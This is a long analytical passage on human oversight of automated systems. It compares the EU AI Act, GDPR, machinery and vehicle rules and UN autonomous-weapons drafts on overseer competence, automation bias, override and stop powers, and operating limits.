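The AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent, trained overseers and support them. Article 4 applies to all AI systems and covers AI literacy, roughly the knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. When it took effect in February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

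Article 26(2) limits the amendment's importance for the credit clerk. Her employer could satisfy Article 4 by offering a decent course, even if she learned little from it. But from December 2027, Article 26(2) will require the person overseeing the model to have the necessary competence, and attending a course does not by itself show that she has it.

| Rule | Who is responsible for competence | Who tests the overseer |
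|---|---|---|
| December 2025 weapons draft | States should train operators and the chain of command | Nobody, although states should test the weapon |
| GDPR guidelines on Article 22 | The controller chooses a competent reviewer | An authority or court, if somebody complains |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns competent, trained people | No set test, although an authority may ask for evidence |
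| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's literacy | Nobody |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer states whether operators need special training | No test in the regulation |

In its ruling against Uber, the Amsterdam court asked how qualified the reviewers were, which people outside an organisation rarely do, but the drivers had already lost their accounts. In airport security, by contrast, EU rules require people who screen bags by X-ray to take regular image-recognition tests and renew their certification. There is no equivalent requirement for people who confirm credit refusals.

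### How accurate outputs reduce checking

Sterz and colleagues quote a classic description of automation bias, in which people use a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that people accept the machine's answer instead of finding and examining the information themselves.

A more accurate model makes the clerk more likely to stop checking, even if she is neither lazy nor acting in bad faith. Suppose that one in 25 of the model's refusals is wrong and a proper check takes six minutes. She then works for two and a half hours, on average, for each mistake she could find. If the developer improves the model so that only one refusal in 100 is wrong, this rises to ten hours. Her checks now confirm the model's answer 99 times out of 100, so she starts to skip the tedious parts, such as comparing birth dates. Nobody tells her about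 the errors she misses, so the shortcuts seem harmless. Eventually she gets the file with another woman's debts in it and confirms the refusal.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this process in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants operated a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes failed. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. This difference appeared only when participants had other tasks to do at the same time, and they monitored well when that was their only task.

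The clerk's mistake is an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An air-defence operator makes an error of commission by firing at an airliner that the battery has labelled a missile. The operator makes an error of omission by waiting for an alarm when the battery has failed to detect a real missile that the operator could have seen on the raw radar picture. Lenders risk errors of omission when software selects doubtful files for human review, because the clerk may never open a wrongly refused application that the software did not select.

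*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with students in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with a highly reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid recommended something that the instruments plainly contradicted, these students followed it about two thirds of the time.

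Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. The provider must supply a high-risk system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A missing alert is not obviously an output, although the separate duty to let overseers detect anomalies partly covers such cases. The weapons draft does not distinguish the two errors either, but it says States should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which is broad enough to cover both.

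The non-binding draft thus addresses the bias itself, while the binding AI Act addresses only awareness of it. Neither specifies which measures would work. A provider could arguably comply with the Act by displaying an on-screen warning, which the clerk would soon stop reading. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the September session that it attached particular importance to preserving the provision on automation bias. Stop Killer Robots regards the bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

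### Experiments on the public and on professionals

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias to date, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They gave a first answer, some received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and all could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

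This slightly complicates a duty to support AI literacy, because a short course might move an employee from the first group to the second. The experiment cannot show whether that happens, since it compared different people and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with no experience of air defence, and they made no real decisions about launching missiles.

Professionals do better, but not by as much as one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all performed about equally well. When it was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still misled the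 very experienced radiologists in many cases they would normally have got right.

Those studies predate the language models that professionals now use. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a language model's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors who saw only correct advice. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial did not measure how much worse untrained doctors would have done. But the errors lowered scores even after 20 hours of training, which is probably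 more than most employers will offer under Article 4.

Working conditions and attitudes also affect whether people catch a system's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while paying for good performance had no consistent effect. An employer creates the same incentive to accept errors by requiring a clerk to fill in a form when she overturns an automated refusal but not when she confirms one.

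### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and engage missiles and aircraft largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In both cases the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

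The British inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The system's operators had about a minute to decide. Their training was complete but focused on generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and on reacting quickly instead of recognising false alarms. It had also taught them to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

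In a 2005 report, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of training. Patriot operated largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust the software. The board thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Much of the danger comes from how rare missile attacks were compared with aircraft sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack involved one missile, that every sortie passed within range of a battery, and that the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would then report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. It would be true that the software is 99.99% accurate with aircraft, but a crew would still have good reason to doubt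 a particular missile warning.

The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, later argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

Teaching crews to distrust their equipment would not be enough. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Sterz and colleagues also note that people sometimes override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Overseers need to be able to judge when a system's output is reliable, and this is considerably harder to teach than general trust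 or suspicion.

### Remedies

**Training.** In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). This is plausible because a recommendation can remind people of the training, but nothing prompts them to recall it when the system fails to raise an alert.

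Letting people experience failures seems to work better than describing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. The study was small, but the result fits the Patriot case, where crews had practised firing quickly but had too little practice with false alarms. The credit clerk would probably learn more from an afternoon with 20 old files in which the agency had merged the wrong records than from a lecture on cognitive bias.

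**Seeded test errors.** Because real threats are rare, airport scanners sometimes add an image of a fictional gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then tell the screener whether they caught it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people in a laboratory search task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards.

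A lender could do the same. If the clerk reviews 75 real files a day and one in 100 is wrong, she sees a wrong refusal on only about half of her working days. Adding three planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong files to nearly 5% and let the lender give her prompt feedback. It would also provide the test that the laws leave out, because after a month the lender would know how many of the 60 planted errors she had caught. The lender must remove the planted files before anyone receives a letter. The greater weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a clerk might become excellent at spotting merged records and still miss something new. She might also start to suspect good files, so the lender should count false alarms as well.

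An air-defence unit cannot safely feed false missile detections to a live battery, but it can in a simulator. The weapons draft called for realistic simulations to test the weapon, and armies could also use them to test the crew.

Rotating people between tasks is a sensible precaution because attention declines during long watches, often within half an hour. Rotation does little to reduce misplaced trust, since a rested clerk may believe the model as readily as a tired one. It is more promising if it includes periods of work without the machine. In a 1996 simulator study, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people noticed more automation failures after a short period of manual control.

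Unaided work may also preserve the competence that oversight depends on. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a lender should be wary of assuming that a clerk who was competent when hired will remain so after three years of confirming scores.

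**Judging before seeing the output.** The clerk could read the file and record her own decision before the software shows her the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

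Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A lender may find this acceptable, especially if a second person looks at the files on which the clerk and the model disagree. But judging first takes up much of the time that the model was supposed to save, and a missile crew with 7.6 seconds cannot do it at all.

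Sterz and colleagues describe a compromise in which software gives a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it without human review. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improves accuracy for some tasks, but nobody checks the cases in which the single answer is wrong. The method would therefore not have saved the Tornado if "missile" had been the only answer in the set.

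The AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. Article 14(5) prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses. Separate verification is important because two people looking at the same score on one screen may be little better than one. Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with individuals and found that the crews were just as likely to follow wrong advice from an automated aid and to miss events that the aid had not flagged.

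## Authority and practical ability to intervene

Suppose the clerk has compared the birth dates and concluded that the two debts belong to someone else. She may be able to overturn this refusal. She may also be able to stop the scoring model, which could be warranted because the agency has probably merged other people's records too. Or she could set the score aside and assess the application herself, if the lender still has a manual procedure.

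Stopping the system has a wider effect than changing a single output, because it affects every decision until someone restarts the system. Taking over is usually the most demanding of these powers, because the person then has to do the machine's work. A driver who takes the wheel must be fit to drive, and an air-defence crew that takes over from the software must be able to identify targets without it.

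An overseer may formally have any of these powers but be unable to use it. The lender's manual may allow the clerk to overturn refusals, but the software may discard her changes, or her manager may give her a poor review for making them. The laws compared here usually address her authority, sometimes address whether the system lets her use it, and rarely address whether her manager can penalize her for using it.

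### Deactivation clauses in the weapons drafts

Article 57 of the 1977 protocol already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive. But it does not require the weapon to have a control that lets them do so.

Pakistan distinguished judgement from control in the expert group in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. Judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful, and control is the ability to act on that judgement, for instance by halting an attack or changing its target. A year later Pakistan added that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If the rules required only care, a careful commander would satisfy them even when using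 a weapon that nobody could stop.

The deactivation clause in the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS included the phrase "in a timely manner". In the September session, the United States objected to the phrase because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed feasible measures to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for.

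The United States borrowed this test from the convention's protocol on landmines, and it suits a weapon that an army has left behind better than a drone in flight. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck that a drone is about to hit, the drone still serves its military purpose, but its operator has good reason to stop it. The United States covered that case with a second proposal, for feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. In one respect this was better than the December draft, because the operator could spare the bus without disabling the drone.

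Both American proposals depend on what is feasible. The United States argued that some measures, such as assessing the anticipated effects, are always necessary, but that intervening during operation is sometimes impossible. Finland similarly and rightly noted that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack, although the weapon's own software might still do so. However, designers partly choose where that point lies. A missile's operator needs a data link to intervene after launch, and with one can divert the missile shortly before impact. If feasibility depends only on the weapon as built, states have little reason to pay for the link.

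China preferred to address design, proposing that developers include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". The ICRC opposed weakening the measures any further, pointing out that the deactivation clause already required only that users be able to deactivate a weapon.

Some version of the clause probably survived, because neither Human Rights Watch nor 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions from the final report. The South Korean article reports that the final text dropped a related safeguard, a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Norway had defended that limit as a practical way to make a weapon wait for fresh authorisation. The text also dropped a clause requiring a person to make or approve any substantial change to a weapon's mission parameters. Belgium had wanted to tighten that clause because it would have allowed an employee of the manufacturer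 to give the approval.

The adopted text may have kept some wording on the subject. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier (United Nations transcript).

On 3 September Stop Killer Robots warned that the revised draft could let states choose which of the surviving control measures, if any, to apply. Australia had already said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Israel wanted the text to present them as examples.

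### Authority to change a decision

Data protection law concentrates on the power to change a decision. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, call a person who reviews an automated decision afterwards a "human on request". European guidelines expect this reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome, but she may need more than that. If a lender has already sent a refusal, for example, she has to be able to reopen the application and have the score recalculated with corrected data.

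Rejected applicants can hardly check whether the clerk reviewing an automated decision is able to overturn it. Lazcoz and de Hert note that no individual right gives people information about the human in the loop or access to that person. They would therefore require the organisation to show, through its data protection impact assessment, that human intervention has a real influence. This seems more promising than relying on complaints from applicants who cannot see how the review works.

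California's rules require the same authority. They also generally allow a business to refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

The UK statute requires "meaningful human involvement" but does not mention authority. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. It wrote this guidance under the old Article 22, but review by someone who cannot change the decision would hardly count as meaningful involvement under the new wording either.

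### Override and stop under the AI Act

Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse an individual output. Reversal is the weakest of these options because it comes after the output has taken effect. For example, a lender can reopen a refused mortgage application, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to buy.

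The right not to use the system implies some power to take over, since someone still has to decide on the loan. But Article 14 does not require the lender to keep a manual procedure or staff who can carry it out. A clerk who rejects the score may therefore have to leave the application undecided.

Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Both points apply as appropriate and proportionate, so the clerk may be able to override scores while only a risk manager can stop the model. The provider supplies the means to intervene, and the lender must give its overseers the necessary authority under Article 26(2). If the provider's override works but the lender's own workflow software does not apply it, the lender is at fault.

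In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Tristan Radtke finds that effective oversight depends in particular on effective tools in practice. He also thinks the AI Act's approach and Article 22 of the GDPR may work well together. In the credit case they fit together fairly well, because the Act requires a working override and the data protection guidelines require a person with the authority to use it.

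The two-person check for remote biometric identification in Article 14(5) lets either person block action on a face match by declining to confirm it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but they will also confirm only 81% of true ones. This is sensible when confirming a false match means arresting the wrong person, but the same rule would be dangerous for an air-defence battery, where rejecting a true match may mean failing to intercept a warhead.

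The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. If the operator is a junior officer and the other person is their superior, the operator may be unable to use their veto in practice.

### Stopping safely

Under the Machinery Regulation, most machines need an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly and that works in every operating mode. It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. A manufacturer may omit the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, but must not use one in place of other protection.

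The words "without creating additional risks" matter because cutting the power can be dangerous. A crane with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops, so the machine has to hold or lower the load first. The machine should end up in what engineers call a safe state. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines this roughly as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. Engineers still have to work out which state that is for each machine and each kind of failure.

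For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation allows the supervisor to use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These actions must be possible only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

Stopping a car is harder because of the traffic behind it. Suppose an automated car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a crest, and the next driver, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, first sees it from 100 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 50 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared over the remaining 50 metres, the driver still hits the car at about 80 kilometres an hour. Regulation No. 157 therefore requires the car to search for the safest stopping place it can reach.

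Moving a vehicle to a safer place can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

The air-defence battery has no single safe condition. Suppose it is tracking four objects, and the operator realises that three are missiles and one is an airliner. Switching the battery off saves the airliner but lets the missiles through. Cancelling only the engagement against the airliner, if the controls allow it, spares the airliner and lets the battery keep engaging the missiles. American air-defence doctrine already has separate commands for stopping fire. "Cease fire" stops new launches but lets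 interceptors in flight continue, while "hold fire" also calls for stopping those in flight if technically possible.

The December weapons draft had no equivalent of the safe state. A missile that destroys itself over a town still drops debris on it. China noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, which may be sensible for an attack drone. In a defensive battery, the same feature would let an enemy disable a town's defence by jamming the connection.

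### Penalties for disagreeing with the machine

The table summarises which powers each text gives the overseer.

| Text | Change an output | Stop the system | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 weapons draft | Not stated | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Not stated |
| GDPR guidelines, California, UK guidance | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
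| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Yes, in a safe state | Implied at most |
| Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | No | Yes | Only to reach a safe position |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes, by steering or braking | Yes | Yes |

None of these texts expressly protects overseers from being punished for using their powers. Ross and Herman (2023) reported on overseers who faced this risk in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days older patients would need in a rehabilitation facility. Its case managers could depart from the prediction, but internal documents showed that the company wanted them to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Former employees said that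 those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

For a 20-day stay, a 1% margin is just under five hours, so one extra day would be five times the margin. If managers could average across their patients, they could lengthen one stay only by shortening others. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was a guide and was not used to make coverage decisions. That may accurately describe the formal process, but it doesn't address the criticism of the targets.

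A lender can create similar pressure without threatening anyone, by requiring a written justification only when a clerk overturns a refusal. If each justification takes ten minutes and she normally spends six minutes on a file, three justifications put her five files behind. If she instead had to give a one-line reason for every decision, confirming a refusal would no longer be easier than overturning it. The lender could also ask for full justifications for a random sample of all her decisions.

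Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires digital labour platforms such as Uber to give the people who oversee their automated systems the authority to override decisions. It also protects these overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but overturning a system's decisions does not in itself count as reporting a breach.

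### What a low override rate proves

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Employment officers could change the result. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Critics blamed a lack of time, fear of supervisors and the belief that the software was objective.

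The overturn rate alone is not enough to tell whether the officers were doing their job. If a lender's model makes 10,000 refusals and 1% are wrong, a perfect reviewer overturns 100. A reviewer who overturns 100 at random has the same rate but corrects only one mistake on average. The rate is even less informative in small samples. At the same error rate, a clerk reviewing 100 refusals has a 37% chance of receiving no wrong ones, so a clerk who overturns nothing may have had nothing to correct.

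A low rate becomes strong evidence once someone has measured the errors independently, for example by rechecking a random sample of files. A reviewer cannot correct more mistakes than she overturns decisions, so:

*share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate*

If 4% of a model's refusals are wrong and reviewers overturn 0.58% of all refusals, they catch at most 14.5% of the mistakes. The true share could be much lower, since some of the overrides may be wrong. For the Polish system, this calculation would require agreement on which profile each person should have had.

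The override rate can also fall for good reasons, as when developers use earlier overrides to correct the model. A high rate may mean that reviewers are attentive, or that they distrust a model that is usually right. A change in the rate after the employer drops a quota or a one-sided form is more informative. If overrides triple while the model and the applicants stay the same, the quota or form had probably been deterring reviewers from overriding the model.

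Under the UK guidance, reviewers may in effect be making solely automated decisions if they routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A lender with a 0.5% override rate would therefore need evidence that its clerks genuinely assessed the other 99.5% of files.

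## Limits set before the system is used

An override is useful only if someone is present when the system acts and has time to use it. The missile crew with 7.6 seconds barely has time, and nobody at the lender is watching when the software refuses an application at three in the morning. People can still control such systems through operating limits, which are set before use and restrict where, when and for how long a system may act, and what it may act on.

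### Limits on weapons, cars and credit models

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks in a valley four kilometres wide, for 30 minutes and with at most two attacks. Restricting the target type to tanks excludes lorries and buses, and restricting the area keeps the drone away from the village in the next valley. If the commander checked the valley just before launch, the time limit keeps that information from becoming more than half an hour old during the operation. If the software mistakes tractors for tanks, the limit on attacks means the drone can destroy two tractors at most.

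*A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025), by Article 36, the NGO that coined "meaningful human control", lists limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the core elements of effective rules. The ICRC wanted a stricter limit on targets, allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it is used that way, and it may be back on its normal route when the weapon strikes. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers.

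For automated cars, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157 confines automated lane keeping to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Within those bounds, the manufacturer declares further conditions, such as weather and light. The AI Act relies on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions.

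| System | Main limits | Who sets them | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Targets, duration, area, scale | The commander, within what the weapon allows | Timers, navigation, target recognition, orders |
| Automated car | Type of road, speed, weather | The regulation and the manufacturer | The car checks conditions and demands a takeover |
| Credit model | Intended purpose | The provider | The lender's legal duty to follow the instructions |

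The credit model's limit is the weakest, because the software need not enforce it. A lender could run job applicants through the model and get a plausible score for each. A weapon's limits vary in strength. A timer is simple and reliable, but an enemy can jam the satellite navigation that keeps a drone inside its area. The restriction to tanks depends on the same software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain, so it does not protect a tractor that the software has labelled a tank.

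### What testing can establish

Before relying on limits, a commander needs evidence of how the weapon behaves inside them. Statistics puts a price on that evidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a convenient rule:

*highest error rate still plausible after n flawless trials ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 300 flawless trials, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that an air-defence battery mistakes fewer than one airliner in 10,000 for a missile takes about 30,000 flawless trials. Running that many trials with real airliners is impractical, so developers have to rely heavily on simulation, and the result holds only for conditions like those they simulated.

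Operating limits reduce the number of conditions in which a system must be tested. An air-defence battery that must work over land and sea, with and without jamming, and in light, medium and heavy air traffic faces 12 combinations of conditions. If performance in one combination is a poor guide to performance in the others, each needs its own trials. Restricting the battery to the open sea in light traffic leaves two combinations to test, one with jamming and one without.

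The ICRC wanted states to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable" environments. On 3 September, Russia proposed shorter wording about realistic simulations in the "expected" environments, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC's wording is better because an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody expected. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set beforehand to suit the intended purpose. A good test result for consumer loans is therefore poor evidence that a model works for farm mortgages.

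### Systems that change after approval

Much of this evidence goes out of date when somebody changes the software or when the software learns from new data. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, to show that it meets the requirements, after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

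For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A credit model's provider might specify that the model recalculates its weights every month, uses no new kinds of data, and returns to the previous version if accuracy drops below a set level. Monthly updates within those bounds would not require a new assessment, but adding applicants' shopping records probably would.

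The Act also requires providers to reduce harmful feedback loops in such systems. Lending is prone to them because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly rejects everyone in one neighbourhood, the lender never gets the repayment data that would correct the model.

Under the Machinery Regulation, which sets a firmer limit, machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. A warehouse vehicle, for example, may learn a faster route only if the route stays within that space. A software update that affects an automated car's approved characteristics goes back to the approval authority.

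Most high-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply come under those rules only after their design changes significantly. A lender with a mediocre model from 2026 may therefore have a reason not to redesign it. Even an unchanged model can end up operating outside the conditions it was tested in, because a recession can change who applies for loans and who repays them.

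In Geneva, the 3 September draft required states to review modified weapons. The United States said it could not accept the clause, and Russia called it redundant. Britain objected that the clause covered whether the modification was lawful rather than whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully. Brazil considered the clause absolutely central and suggested earlier American wording as a possible compromise. 한겨레21 found no such clause in the final report. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol may partly fill the gap for states that joined it, since the ICRC and many governments read it as covering modifications that alter a weapon's function.

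States also disagreed about changes during an operation. According to another United Nations transcript, Israel objected to the clause requiring a person to approve changes to a weapon's mission parameters, arguing that lawful updates may happen within predefined legal and technical constraints without anyone involved in real time. It proposed instead to bar only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Israel's argument about predefined constraints is close to the AI Act's exemption for learning systems. A major difference is that the Act requires the provider to document and assess the planned changes first.

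### The dispute over continuous control

States had disagreed for longer, and more deeply, about a person's role while the weapon is operating. In 2025, the United States argued that human control is a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States also opposed treating judgement and control as a single standard, because states understood the combined phrase differently.

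The July 2026 draft still used "human judgement and control". During the September session, the chair suggested changing this to "control and human judgement". He added that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law.

Israel welcomed the reversal. It said the old phrase strongly suggested ongoing human control over the system's operation, while people can also exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Britain likewise thought human mechanisms are only one part of how states control their armed forces and weapons.

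Pakistan worried that attaching "human" only to judgement might lead readers to conclude that a machine could control itself. It also disliked the word "provided", because a determination made before launch might then satisfy the requirement by itself. Norway said that a determination before activation is sometimes enough but not always, because Article 57 of the 1977 protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

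Ireland proposed instead that people must keep the "capacity to give effect to" their judgment "throughout the operation" of the system, though their control need not be constant and direct. Singapore objected that air defence allows only seconds to act, and also thought the requirement contradicted the notion of autonomy.

Israel argued that humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use, and proposed that the paragraph require only a lawful outcome. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the precautions required by Article 57, because a commander who checks nothing and hits a tank by chance has achieved a lawful outcome without taking them.

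The ICRC took a position between Ireland's critics and those who wanted people to control the weapon directly. It held that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Under this view, a weapon that nobody steers after launch can be acceptable, as long as the limits are tight enough for its user to foresee what it will do. This is also why the ICRC regarded the limits as a minimum, while Canada saw them as measures to choose from according to the circumstances.

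On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that added "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people should consider. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference and might excuse unmonitored attacks whenever fighting was intense.

The report adopted the next day, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, uses the phrase "control and human judgement". According to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, people must exercise both to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and the report specifies how they do so and which measures are relevant. The summary matches wording the United States had suggested. Human Rights Watch reads the final text as covering only humanitarian law, though Norway had understood the American wording to include human rights law as far as it applies in war.

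The paragraph numbers shifted as the group removed text. Turkey's statement on the last evening, in another United Nations transcript, places the control measures in paragraph 36 and legal reviews in paragraph 37, which would put testing and the other risk-reduction measures in paragraph 38. The group may also have rewritten the clause on mission parameters along the lines Israel proposed. That would explain why Turkey still referred to mission parameters in 36(d) after the requirement for human approval was removed.

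The reversed phrase probably matters less than the removal of the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. That ban, which 한겨레21 reports is no longer in the final report, was the clearest statement of control over effects in the drafts. Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought the clause duplicated the general duty to use these weapons lawfully. Austria was baffled because the clause had long been in the text and no delegation had objected.

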